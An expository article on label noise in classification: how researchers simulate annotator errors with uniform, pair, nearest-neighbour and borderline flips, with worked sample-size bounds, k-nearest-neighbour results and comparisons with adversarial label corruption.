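# Learning from unreliable human annotators: random and nearest-neighbour label flips and how much of them learners tolerate

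## Human labelling errors and how they are simulated

In supervised classification, a machine learning program uses labelled examples to learn a rule for classifying new instances. Each example pairs an instance (a photograph, an e-mail, a heart trace) with a label naming its class. People often supply these labels, and they get some wrong. To measure how much these errors harm learning, researchers usually take a dataset whose labels they trust, replace a share of the labels with wrong ones, train a classifier on the result and test it.

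An example's clean label is its correct class, and its observed label is the one the learner receives, which may differ. A label flip replaces a clean label with a wrong one, and the noise rate, η, is the probability that an example's label is wrong. A flip changes only the label, so a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" still shows a cat. Frénay and Verleysen make this point early in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (2014), a survey whose categories many later papers use.

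### How annotators go wrong

Some labelling errors are lapses. Sáez (2022), in *Noise Models in Classification*, lists weariness, routine and hasty examination among the human causes of wrong labels. Such errors presumably affect easy and hard examples alike. The uniform random flip is based on this assumption. It changes an example's label to one of the other classes, each equally likely, regardless of the example's features. Frénay and Verleysen compare the annotator in this model to an absent-minded professor.

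Errors from lack of skill are harder to classify. In *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation*, Keswani, Celis and colleagues (2023) treat errors from fatigue and oversight as noise, but those from uneven skill as systematic. In their stylised two-class model, an annotator biased against one group of inputs labels that group correctly only half the time and everything else correctly. If the two groups are the same size, the annotator's noise rate is 25%, but all the errors fall in one group, whereas uniform random flips would spread them across both. Researchers still use uniform random flips to simulate unskilled annotators. *SoQal* (2020), a method in which a program learning from heart signals chooses when to question an expert, treats random flips as an extreme but plausible case when labellers are poorly trained or the task is too difficult. A pair flip, which changes each class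 to one fixed, usually similar, class, better simulates an annotator who repeatedly confuses the same two classes.

Other examples are hard for anyone to label. A doctor may lack a test result, or a patient may answer the same question differently the second time. Often the example looks like a member of another class, and two kinds of flip imitate this. The nearest-neighbour flip gives an example the class of the closest example from a different class, measured by distance in some feature space (a numerical description of the examples). The borderline flip changes the labels of only those examples that lie closest to another class. Annotators who cannot tell at all may choose a catch-all label such as "other". Sáez lists a model of this in which every flipped example gets the same default label.

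Annotators can also disagree because the classes themselves are ambiguous. Frénay and Verleysen note that experts who read electrocardiograms seldom agree on the exact boundaries of a signal pattern. A pair flip can simulate confusion between two overlapping classes, but only roughly, because every flip starts from a clean label and there may be no single clean label when the classes are a matter of judgement.

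Recording errors occur after the annotator has judged the example, such as when someone clicks the wrong button by accident or misunderstands the feedback button of a spam filter. Frénay and Verleysen cite estimates that around 5% of the entries in real-world databases contain encoding errors when nobody takes specific measures against them. Uniform random flips are the natural way to simulate recording errors, since an accidental click has little to do with the example's features.

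### The transition matrix

A transition matrix contains the probability of each observed label given the true class. Each row stands for a true class and sums to 1. The table below shows two matrices for the classes cat, dog and fox, both at η = 0.3.

| True class | Uniform: "cat" | Uniform: "dog" | Uniform: "fox" | Pair: "cat" | Pair: "dog" | Pair: "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
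| dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| fox | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

Frénay and Verleysen describe the uniform case with a biased coin and a fair die. The coin toss determines whether the label is wrong, and if it is, a roll of the die, which has one face for each remaining class, determines the wrong label. With c classes, each wrong label has probability η/(c − 1), the form that *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) uses. The pair flips in the table follow the pattern that *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls circular, in which each class flips to the next and the last flips to the first. Both matrices give the same share of wrong labels, but the most probable wrong label is twice as probable under pair flips as under uniform flips, so it becomes as probable as the correct label at a lower noise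 rate. The tolerance limit is the noise rate at which the correct label stops being the most probable observed label.

Papers name noise models inconsistently. Sáez found the uniform random flip called "symmetric", "uniform" and "random", but also found "symmetric" and "uniform" used for a second model, which draws the new label with equal probability from all classes, including the original. In that second model, a noise level of 30% on three classes gives a true noise rate of only 20%, because a third of the redrawn labels keep their original class. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* uses "uniform" even more broadly, for any noise that a single matrix describes.

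One matrix is enough only when all examples of a class have the same probabilities of being mislabelled. If a blurred photo of a cat is more likely to be labelled a dog than a sharp one is, each example x needs its own matrix, which *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* writes as T(x). Averaging these matrices over each class always gives a single table with the right totals, but the table doesn't show which examples were more likely to be mislabelled.

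### What an error depends on

Frénay and Verleysen classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. In the simplest case, "noisy completely at random", errors depend on neither the example's features nor its true class. Uniform random flips are of this kind. In the next case, "noisy at random", errors depend only on the true class. The paper's example is a medical study that confirms disease in patients by biopsy but checks healthy controls with a cheaper, less reliable test, so errors are more common among the controls. In the most general case, "noisy not at random", errors also depend on the features, and can concentrate near the boundary between classes or in sparse regions where an expert has seen few similar cases. A low overall noise rate is then not very informative, since errors may be dense in one region and almost absent elsewhere.

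*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) applies the scheme to crowd workers, placing random human errors in the first category and examples that people find hard in the last, and speculates that the random errors are easier to fix. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, instead uses "noisy at random" for random errors that depend on the example, reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses, and warns that no version of the three-way split is universally accepted. The plainer term "instance-dependent noise" avoids this disagreement and covers any label noise where the chance of an error, or the wrong label it produces, depends on the individual example.

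The words "probability or destination" matter in that definition because a flip model involves two separate choices: which examples to flip and what labels to give them. Sáez calls the first step selection and the second disruption, and classifies each by the information it uses. The nearest-neighbour flip shows why a model needs a category for each step. Its selection is completely random, as in the uniform random flip, because it ignores the example's features and class. Its disruption is instance-dependent because the new label comes from the closest example of another class, and so depends on both the example's features and its class.

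Borderline flips differ in how the experimenter chooses which examples to corrupt. In one version that Sáez describes, the choice is based on a score, calculated by dividing each example's distance to the nearest example of its own class by its distance to the nearest example of another class. A high score means that an example of another class is relatively close. Position can also decide which examples are mislabelled while chance decides the new label. This may be realistic, since Frénay and Verleysen mention evidence from a text-entailment dataset (pairs of sentences, where the annotator judges whether one follows from the other) that annotators labelled the more difficult samples at random. Nearest-neighbour flips are therefore only a partial model of confusion, because they capture which label a confused annotator would choose but not that some examples are far more likely to cause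 confusion than others.

### Why experimenters inject errors

Using real mistakes instead of simulated ones requires someone to know which labels are wrong. Frénay and Verleysen found only a few datasets with identified errors, among them a corrected version of a Reuters news collection and a set of e-mails that experts had labelled with unusual care. Checking labels is laborious. For *Learning Sound Event Classifiers from Web Audio with Noisy Labels* (2019), a team checked by hand a random 15% of the noisy clips in each class of a web-audio collection and found some kind of label noise in about 60% of the labels it checked. The remaining clips in the noisy set kept labels of unknown quality.

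When experimenters inject errors themselves, they still have the original label of every flipped example, can set η to 10%, 40% or 80%, and can change the kind of flip while holding everything else fixed. However, the resulting conditions may be unrealistic, as *Learning Sound Event Classifiers from Web Audio with Noisy Labels* also notes. Convenience has also influenced which kinds of flip are studied. Most of the studies that Frénay and Verleysen reviewed used completely random flips, and the 2024 work on boosted decision trees left out instance-dependent noise because it is complex to generate and because leaving it out made comparison easier with other studies, which had not used it. Frénay and Kabán (2014) wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that it was still unclear when each of the three types of noise is the most realistic.

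The original labels may also contain errors, which change the true noise rate. If 5% of the labels in a two-class dataset are already wrong and an experimenter flips 20% of all labels at random, the true noise rate is 23%, because the flips make another 19% of the labels wrong and correct 1%. Performance in the *SoQal* experiments occasionally improved when labels were flipped, and *SoQal* hypothesises that this was due to errors already present in the public datasets.

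### Three meanings of "tolerates noise"

A classifier's error against clean labels and its error against noisy labels are different quantities, and papers do not always make clear which one they report. Diochnos calls the first the risk and the second the disagreement rate. For two classes and uniform random flips he links them in a line of algebra. A classifier disagrees with the observed label either when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped, so that

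noisy error = (1 − η) × clean error + η × (1 − clean error) = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

At a noise rate of η = 0.2, a perfect classifier has a noisy error of 20%, one with a clean error of 5% has 23%, and one with a clean error of 10% has 26%. The noise greatly inflates the measured error, but the better classifier still has the lower noisy error at any noise rate below one half.

In one sense, a learner tolerates label noise if the best classifier on noisy data is also the best on clean data. Frénay and Verleysen similarly call a training method noise-robust if the classifier it produces is wrong equally often with and without the noise. This property holds for a learner that directly minimises the number of errors, but doing so is rarely feasible. Practical learners minimise a smoother penalty instead, and Frénay and Verleysen report that the penalties behind logistic regression, support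 vector machines and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost all lack the property, even under uniform random flips.

"Tolerance" can also mean that the learner can still find a good classifier with more data. In the example above, the gap between the two classifiers shrank from five points to three, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. In the theorem Diochnos presents, the sufficient number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which at η = 0.4 is 25 times its value at η = 0. A method that is tolerant in this sense can therefore still be useless to someone who can't get more labels.

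Experimental papers mostly use a looser sense of tolerance, meaning that measured performance falls only a little or stays above that of a rival. Such measurements can mislead when the test labels contain errors. Frénay and Verleysen describe a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5%, tested against labels of which 6% are wrong. Its measured error is 5.5% if all the filter's mistakes coincide with the annotators', 6.5% if none do, and otherwise somewhere in between. A filter that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would have a measured error of zero and a true error of 6%. A classifier can learn to copy the annotators' mistakes when flips depend on the features, but not when they are uniformly random, which is why uniform random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers.

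*SoQal* reports that, on one dataset, its method outperformed rival methods whose expert made no errors, even with random or nearest-neighbour flips in up to 80% of its own expert's answers. Performance was measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On another dataset, in one configuration, the method's AUC fell from 0.679 to 0.556 as random flips rose from 5% to 80%, a loss of about two thirds of its margin over chance. The method is selective about when it asks the expert for a label, so the training set need not be 80% wrong even if the expert is wrong 80% of the time.

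## Uniform random flips and how much of them a learner can tolerate

To apply uniform random flips to a training set, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each example and flips the label if the number is below η. Experimenters normally leave the test labels unchanged so that they can measure clean error. Because each example has its own draw, the number of wrong labels varies between runs. With η = 0.3 and 1,000 examples, the average is 300 and the standard deviation is about 14. An experimenter who wants exactly 300 wrong labels can pick 300 examples at random and flip their labels.

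### Two conventions for one percentage

Some experimenters use the other model that Sáez found under the name "uniform", which redraws a label from all K classes, including the original. If p is the probability of a redraw, the true noise rate is η = p(K − 1)/K (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*). The table shows how much the choice of model matters.

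| Number of classes K | True η when p = 40% | True η when p = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 39.6% | 99% |

With a hundred classes the two conventions produce nearly the same amount of noise, but with two classes the redraw convention produces half as much. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, used both, calling the redraw version "Uniform" and the version that excludes the original class "Flip", and ran each at eleven settings from 0 to 100%. Several of their datasets have ten classes. At a setting of 90%, "Uniform" leaves the correct label on 19% of the corrupted portion of such a dataset and puts each wrong label on 9%, so the correct label is still the most common. "Flip" at 90% makes all ten labels equally common, so the labels contain no information about the correct class. Results under the two conventions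 therefore can't be compared at the same nominal noise rate without converting one rate to the other.

### Why the ranking of classifiers survives

Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) introduced random flips into learning theory for the two-class case. It gives the example of a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller thoroughly during a training period. Occasionally the official misses a smuggler's contraband, or blames an innocent traveller for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage. Angluin and Laird assume that each traveller is mislabelled independently with the same probability η, and that the choice of travellers is reliable.

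Suppose that η is 0.3 and the official considers a rule with a clean error of 10%. Out of 1,000 travellers, the rule classifies 900 correctly, but 270 of these have a flipped label and so appear to contradict it. It misclassifies the other 100, and 70 of these have an intact label that exposes the mistake. The rule therefore disagrees with 340 labels. A perfect rule disagrees with 300, all of them flips. These counts fit the identity from the previous section,

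noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

As long as η is below one half, any two rules therefore keep their order, even if every rule is imperfect. At η = 0.5, all rules disagree with half the labels, so they cannot be ranked. Above one half, the order reverses because the labels fit the opposite of the correct rule better than the correct rule itself.

The identity concerns averages over unlimited data. Angluin and Laird had to change both the method and the analysis to handle a finite sample. With clean data and a finite list of candidate rules, a learner can choose any rule that agrees with every example. But a single wrong label can eliminate the correct rule, and perhaps every other rule too. They therefore have the learner choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

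### The price in examples

How many examples does this learner need? Let ε be the clean error that the chosen rule must stay below, δ the acceptable probability of failure, and N the number of candidate rules, one of which is correct. On average the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and any rule with a clean error of ε or more disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The gap between them is ε(1 − 2η). If every rule's measured disagreement rate falls within half this gap of its average, no bad rule can beat the correct one. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray, then gives a sufficient number of examples, here in the form that Diochnos presents:

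m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so a list a thousand times longer adds a fixed number of examples. The noise rate matters much more. The table gives the bound for 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Noise rate η | Multiplier 1/(1 − 2η)² | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
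| 0 | 1 | 2,120 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3,312 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 13,246 |
| 40% | 25 | 52,984 |
| 45% | 100 | 211,933 |

The square arises because random variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap half as wide needs four times as many examples. Going from 40% to 45% noise halves the gap and so quadruples the number of examples needed, just as going from 30% to 40% does. A project that can buy more labels but cannot improve its annotators can offset 10% noise cheaply, but can rarely offset 45% noise.

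The first row of the table overstates how many examples a learner needs when the labels are clean. Angluin and Laird's noise-free method, which picks any rule that fits the data perfectly, needs only ln(N/δ)/ε examples, or 100 here. Most of the jump from 100 to 2,120 comes from the noisy bound's loose dependence on ε, which later work tightened. Diochnos notes that Laird found a version in which the count grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises that version to infinite families of rules, replacing the logarithm of N with the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the rules can produce. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples that suffices then grows as 1/(εΔ²), where Δ is the distance between η and one half. Since Δ is half of 1 − 2η, noise increases the sample size by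 the same factor as before. The table's multipliers are therefore more reliable than its absolute counts.

The learner also needs to know roughly how noisy the labels are to decide when it has enough of them. Angluin and Laird showed that it can work this out from the noisy labels. It guesses an upper limit of 1/4 for η, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample. At each guess it finds the rule with the fewest disagreements and stops if that rule's disagreement rate is far enough below the guess. If η is really 0.3, the procedure very probably stops at 3/8 or 7/16. A learner that plans for 7/16 multiplies its sample size by 64, when 6.25 would have been enough for an η of 0.3.

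The estimate depends on the correct rule being among the candidates. If the best available rule has a clean error of 10% and η is 0.2, the lowest disagreement rate is 26%, and we can't tell from that number alone how much is due to annotators' mistakes and how much to the limitations of the rules. In practice, we usually don't know whether the chosen family of classifiers contains a perfect one.

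### More than two classes

With K classes and a noise rate of η, uniform random flips leave an example with its correct label with probability 1 − η and give it each wrong label with probability η/(K − 1). The tolerance limit is the noise rate at which these probabilities are equal, η = (K − 1)/K: 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. At 80% noise on ten classes, 20% of the examples of a class have the correct label and 8.9% have each wrong label. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) explains the limit as a requirement that correct labels remain the majority of their class, which is true only if "majority" means the largest single group.

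The two-class identity extends with one change. A wrong prediction can now match a flipped label by luck, with probability η/(K − 1), so

noisy error = η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean error.

Under the redraw convention, the expression in brackets is 1 − p. This is easier to interpret because p divides the dataset into a share 1 − p of untouched labels and a share p of purely random ones. The limit is also easier to understand, since η < (K − 1)/K is the same condition as p < 1, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out. For example, in ten-class data with 80% wrong labels, one label in nine is untouched and the rest are random.

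The same argument about gaps applies, with 1 − p in place of 1 − 2η. At 40% noise, the multiplier is about 3.2 for ten classes, compared with 25 for two. With ten classes, it rises to 81 at 80% noise and 8,100 at 89%, just below the 90% limit. By this rough measure, 50,000 photographs at 89% noise are equivalent to about six clean ones. The limit describes what is possible with unlimited data, and a finite dataset becomes useless well before that.

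Noise tolerance also depends on the learner. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves the (K − 1)/K limit for symmetric penalties, meaning those where the penalties for any prediction against all K possible labels add up to the same constant. Counting errors meets this condition, since any prediction is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K labels, but most penalties used to train classifiers don't. Even a symmetric penalty guarantees only that the best classifier on the noisy distribution is also the best on the clean one. A flexible model trained on a finite sample can still memorise individual wrong labels, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which deep networks fit entirely random labels.

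### Classifiers that vote among neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is a useful test of these ideas because it predicts the most common label among the k training examples closest to a new input, rather than choosing from a list of rules. (The nearest-neighbour flip uses the same notion of distance to generate wrong labels.) If all the neighbours belong to the same class and 30% of labels are flipped at random between two classes, one neighbour's label is wrong 30% of the time. A vote among five is wrong 16% of the time, and a vote among 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time.

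Real neighbours don't all belong to the same class, and Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, work out what happens in general for two classes. They assume that the probability of each class changes smoothly across the feature space, so that close inputs tend to have similar labels. They compare the classifier's clean error with the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier could achieve given how much the classes overlap. When both classes have the same noise rate, their bound on the excess has one extra term compared with the noise-free case,

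2η / ((1 − 2η)√k).

This term disappears as k grows. If the dataset grows faster than k, so that the neighbours remain close, the classifier's error approaches the Bayes error, as it would without noise. For a given k, the excess over the Bayes error is proportional to 1/√k, the same rate as for clean labels.

Noise can make the constant much larger even when the rate is unchanged. To bring the extra term below five percentage points, k must be at least 25 at 10% noise, 900 at 30% and 6,400 at 40%. All of those neighbours must also be close enough to the input to be relevant, which takes a far larger dataset. The amount of data needed rises steeply as η approaches one half, much as it does for Angluin and Laird's learner.

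With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of a single neighbour, so correct labels nearby cannot outvote a wrong one. Gao and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no overlap between the classes, its error equals the noise rate η. More data helps only learners that combine labels, because a single copied label is wrong with probability η however many others are available.

The result changes when the two classes have different noise rates. Suppose that annotators miss 40% of positive cases and never mislabel a negative one. Take an input that is truly positive 70% of the time. Its neighbours carry a positive label only 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the time, so a large enough vote will come out negative, and more data will make this wrong answer more certain. The same happens to every input whose true chance of being positive lies between 50% and 83%. Inputs above 83% are still classified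 correctly because their positive labels still outnumber the negative ones.

Gao and colleagues prove that in the limit the error exceeds the Bayes error by at most the probability of landing on such a misled input. To correct for this, they propose estimating the two noise rates and overriding the vote in the affected band. In the example, the corrected classifier would predict "positive" whenever the positive share among the neighbours lies between 30% and 50%. If it uses the true noise rates, its error again converges to the Bayes error. Equal noise rates need no correction, because they pull every class probability towards one half by the same factor and so don't change which class is more likely.

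Bahri and colleagues proved a guarantee for the k-nearest-neighbour vote that allows any pattern of wrong labels but depends on how far apart the corrupted examples are. They illustrated it with two overlapping clouds of points, to which they added 100 wrongly labelled points on a square grid. As they made the grid tighter, a ten-neighbour vote became less accurate and needed more clean examples to compensate, although the number of wrong labels stayed the same. The theorem is limited by measuring spread as the distance between the two closest corrupted points. With a fixed rate of random flips, some pair will be very close once the dataset is large, so the theorem doesn't replace the result of Gao and colleagues. The experiment does show that a vote can tolerate scattered errors more easily than clustered ones.

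### Errors that an adversary chooses

Random flips are not aimed at anything. To see how much of the tolerance depends on this, Diochnos compares them with errors made by an adversary who wants the learner to fail. The answer depends on what the adversary controls.

In the mildest version, malicious classification noise, a biased coin decides for each example whether the adversary may change its label, and the adversary can change nothing else. It can base its choice on everything that happened earlier in the sequence. The number of examples that is enough under random flips is still enough for the learner that minimises disagreements. With two classes, the adversary can only flip a label or leave it correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from any bad rule, so it never worsens the correct rule's position relative to a bad one. The adversary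 therefore does the most damage by flipping every label it can, which is equivalent to random flips.

The proof works only if the correct rule is among the candidates. Otherwise, selective flipping can reverse a ranking that random flips would preserve. Suppose two rules have clean errors of 10% and 12%, make their mistakes on different examples, and the coin allows tampering 10% of the time. If the adversary flips only labels where the second rule is wrong, the first rule's noisy error rises to 11.2% and the second's falls to 10.8%. The learner then picks the worse rule, however much data it has.

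Learners tolerate far less noise when an adversary may replace the input as well as the label. For this model, called malicious noise, Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee a clean error below ε for every distribution of inputs if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. The limit is 9.1% for a target error of 10%, and just under 1% for a target of 1%. It falls as the target gets stricter, unlike the limit for random flips, which is 50% for any target.

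Diochnos gives a proof that uses only two inputs, u and v, which appear with probability 1 − ε and ε. Two candidate rules agree on u and disagree on v, and either could be correct. A learner that gets v wrong already has an error of ε, so it must get v right. Whenever the adversary is allowed to replace an example, it submits v with the wrong label. With ε = 10% and a noise rate of 1/11, a sample of 1,100 examples contains on average 900 copies of u and 100 of v with correct labels, plus 100 copies of v with the wrong label. The learner sees v equally often with each label, and would see the same thing if the other rule were correct, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. At higher noise rates the adversary can submit correctly labelled examples on its extra turns, and the argument still works.

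An adversary limited to labels couldn't do this. At the same noise rate, the coin would let it tamper with only one in eleven copies of v, so correct labels would outnumber flipped ones ten to one. An adversary that can also forge inputs can concentrate all the corruption on a rare case.

An adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt can achieve the same concentration by changing only labels. Diochnos calls this poisoning and separates it from noise, because the adversary has a fixed budget of changes and picks the targets instead of having them selected at random. In his example, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the rules depend only on the number of ones. The best such rule takes a separate majority vote for each count. The adversary picks a set of counts that covers a little over ε of all strings and flips just over half the labels in each, so the learner gets all of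 those strings wrong. To cause a clean error of 10%, the adversary needs to flip only slightly more than 5% of the labels. With enough examples, the same learner would recover from random flips at a rate of 40%, but a larger sample doesn't protect it from poisoning if the budget grows with the sample.

None of the guarantees for random flips covers this case, because they all require correct labels to outnumber wrong ones in every part of the data. Annotators can also cause this kind of damage unintentionally. Keswani and colleagues describe a biased annotator who labels one group correctly only half the time, which destroys all the information about that group at an overall noise rate of 25%.

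### When enough data is not enough

The sample bound shows that the data are enough to identify a good rule, but the learner still has to find it. Angluin and Laird proved that this search can be intractable even for rules as simple as monotone conjunctions, such as "positive if features 2, 5 and 7 are all present". Finding the conjunction that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. They showed this by translating a known hard problem into a set of labelled examples. That problem is to find a small set of points in a network that touches every link.

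The hardness applies to one strategy and does not rule out others. With clean labels, a learner can start with a conjunction of all the features and delete every feature that is absent from some positive example. But one wrong label could make it delete a feature that the correct rule needs. Diochnos outlines a more robust variant that deletes features based only on statistics from a large sample, and it learns conjunctions efficiently despite random flips. The rules in his poisoning example are easier still to learn, because the learner only has to count the labels for each number of ones in the input.

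For some rules, no such detour is known. A parity rule returns whether a hidden subset of a string's bits contains an odd number of ones. Efficient methods can find the subset from clean labels. If the strings have 100 bits and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, then by the bound above, about 23,000 examples are enough to reach 10% error with 95% confidence. But there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and whether any efficient algorithm can find a good one is an open problem. Researchers widely believe that none exists, and several cryptographic systems depend on that assumption.

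## Flips to the nearest differing class and their lower limit

With ten classes, uniform random flips have a tolerance limit of 90%, but only because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. Nearest-neighbour flips often give examples that look alike the same wrong class. In the worst case, this lowers the tolerance limit to 50%, however many classes there are.

### How a program generates the flips

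The generator needs a dataset with trusted labels, a feature space and a flip probability γ. It works in three steps:

1. Convert each example into a list of numbers, which is its position in the feature space.
2. For each example, find the closest example with a different clean label and note its class, here called the rival.
3. Replace each example's label with its rival with probability γ, and otherwise keep the clean label.

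The rival always differs from the clean label, so γ equals the noise rate η. The program has to finish the second step for the whole dataset before it changes any labels. Otherwise a cat already relabelled "dog" would count as a differing neighbour of the other cats, and the program would relabel them "dog" because they lie close to a cat.

*SoQal* uses this procedure to imitate doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis, with the flip probability γ set to 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%. It searches for the closest example from another class in a "compressed subspace" but doesn't name the compression method. The method could be principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the examples vary most, or an internal layer of a trained network. The two methods could match the same heart trace to different examples, so nobody can reproduce the flips exactly from the paper's description.

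Some kind of compression is sensible for heart signals. A raw trace is a long series of voltage readings, and the simplest distance compares two traces reading by reading. Two identical heartbeats that start a fraction of a second apart can then be further from each other than two different rhythms that happen to line up. Compression also speeds up the search, because a dataset of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs and shorter lists of numbers take less time to compare.

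### Related generators

Pair flips need no search because the experimenter decides in advance which class each class will turn into. Many papers call them "asymmetric", but Sáez found that the word is also used for several other models. In some papers it means that each class has its own noise rate, and in others that some wrong labels are more likely than others. In two-class data it can mean that only one class flips. If the classes are equally large and only the positives flip, at 40%, the overall noise rate is 20%, but the positives are as close to being mostly mislabelled as they would be if both classes flipped at 40%.

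An experimenter can also use a trained network's mistakes to decide which wrong labels to assign. In *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020) swapped labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, according to a network's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each other class. They call the result "nearest" noise, but the probability of each wrong label depends only on a photograph's class, so two photographs of the same class have the same chance of each wrong label even if one looks like a wolf and the other like a fox.

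Borderline flips also change which examples get a wrong label. In *New Label Noise Injection Methods for the Evaluation of Noise Filters*, Garcia, Lehmann and colleagues designed two methods for making such flips to test filters, programs that try to find and remove mislabelled examples. Randomly flipped labels are often easy to spot because they sit deep inside a cluster of another class. Garcia and colleagues wanted harder and more realistic cases, so they corrupted examples close to the border between classes.

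The R package noisemodel contains two generators adapted from their work. *Neighborwise borderline label noise* ranks the examples by the score that Sáez describes, same-class distance divided by other-class distance, and flips the highest-scoring ones until it reaches the requested noise level. *Non-linearwise borderline label noise* uses a support vector machine to draw a border between the classes, then flips the examples closest to it. Sáez lists gentler models in which examples near the border are more likely, but not certain, to flip, with the chance calculated from the distance to the border using a Gaussian or gamma curve.

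| Generator | Which examples flip | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Any, with equal probability | Any other class, with equal probability |
| Nearest-neighbour | Any, with equal probability | Class of the closest example from another class |
| Pair | Any member of an affected class, with equal probability | One fixed class for each original class |
| Confusion-matrix ("nearest" noise) | Chosen without regard to the individual image | A class that a trained network confuses with the original |
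| Borderline, by ratio | Those with the highest ratio of same-class to other-class distance | Most common class among the k closest examples from other classes |
| Borderline, by fitted border | Those closest to the border | Most common class among the k closest examples from other classes |

### Why the limit falls to one half

In a ten-class dataset with a 60% noise rate, 1,000 images of one class keep 400 correct labels on average. Uniform random flips divide the other 600 among nine classes, about 67 each, so the correct label is still about six times as common as any other. If all 1,000 images have the same nearest differing class, flips to that class produce about 600 copies of one wrong label, which outnumber the 400 correct labels. A learner that follows the most common label will then be wrong about the whole class, and collecting more images with the same noise makes that error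 more certain.

With a single rival, the correct label has probability 1 − η and the rival has probability η. The two are equal at η = 1/2, which is the tolerance limit. More generally, let q be the share of the flips that go to the most common rival. The correct label stays ahead as long as 1 − η > qη, or

η < 1/(1 + q).

When q is 1, the limit is 1/2. When the flips are spread evenly over K − 1 classes, q is 1/(K − 1) and the formula gives the limit for uniform random flips, (K − 1)/K.

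| Share of flips going to the most common rival | Tolerance limit | Correct labels at 60% noise | Copies of the most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (uniform, ten classes) | 90% | 400 | 67 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 400 | 300 |
| 66.7% | 60% | 400 | 400 |
| 80% | 55.6% | 400 | 480 |
| 100% | 50% | 400 | 600 |

The limit for nearest-neighbour flips can therefore be well above one half if similar examples are flipped to different classes. The flips have to be mixed among examples that the learner can't tell apart, and a transition matrix for the whole class may not show whether they are. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cats lie close to the dogs and 500 lie close to the foxes. At 60% noise the class has 400 "cat" labels, 300 "dog" and 300 "fox", so "cat" is the most common. But the cats near the dogs have 200 "cat" labels and 300 "dog" labels. A classifier that treats all cats alike will label them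 correctly, but one that separates the two groups will get both wrong.

The amount of mixing depends partly on the size of the dataset. In a small one, chance largely decides which differing example is closest, so two similar cats may well have different nearest differing classes. As the dataset grows, the gaps between examples shrink. If the classes don't overlap, similar cats increasingly share the same nearest differing class, except where two other classes are equally close. More data therefore pushes the local limit down towards one half.

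Even below the limit, concentrated flips make learning harder than scattered ones do. At 40% noise on ten classes, uniform random flips leave a gap of about 56 percentage points between the correct label and each wrong one. If all the flips go to a single rival class, the gap is 20 points, the same as for two classes. Telling a class from its rival then takes roughly 25 times as many examples as with clean labels, compared with about three times under uniform flips. The other eight classes become slightly easier to rule out, because no labels are flipped to them.

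Pair flips can also reverse the order of two imperfect classifiers at noise rates where a perfect one would still come first. With ten classes, 30% noise and one rival per class, a correct prediction differs from the observed label 30% of the time, a prediction of the rival differs 70% of the time, and a prediction of any other class always differs. A classifier that has a clean error of 10% and never predicts the rival therefore has a noisy error of 37%. A second classifier, with a clean error of 12% made up entirely of predictions of the rival, has a noisy error of 34.8%. Anyone who compares the two on noisy labels will choose the worse one, whereas uniform random flips would have kept them in the right order.

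Results from Shin and colleagues show how much the most common wrong label affects a neural network's accuracy. They mixed pair flips with uniform flips on CIFAR-100 and trained a network with no protection against label noise. The label shares in the table are calculated from their noise settings and rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Pair flips + uniform flips | Correct label | Largest wrong label | Test accuracy |
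|---|---|---|---|
| 40% + 0% | 60% | 40% | 45.3% |
| 30% + 10% | 60% | 30% | 49.9% |
| 20% + 20% | 60% | 20% | 53.0% |
| 40% + 10% | 50% | 40% | 38.0% |
| 30% + 30% | 40% | 30% | 35.9% |
| 20% + 50% | 30% | 21% | 32.9% |

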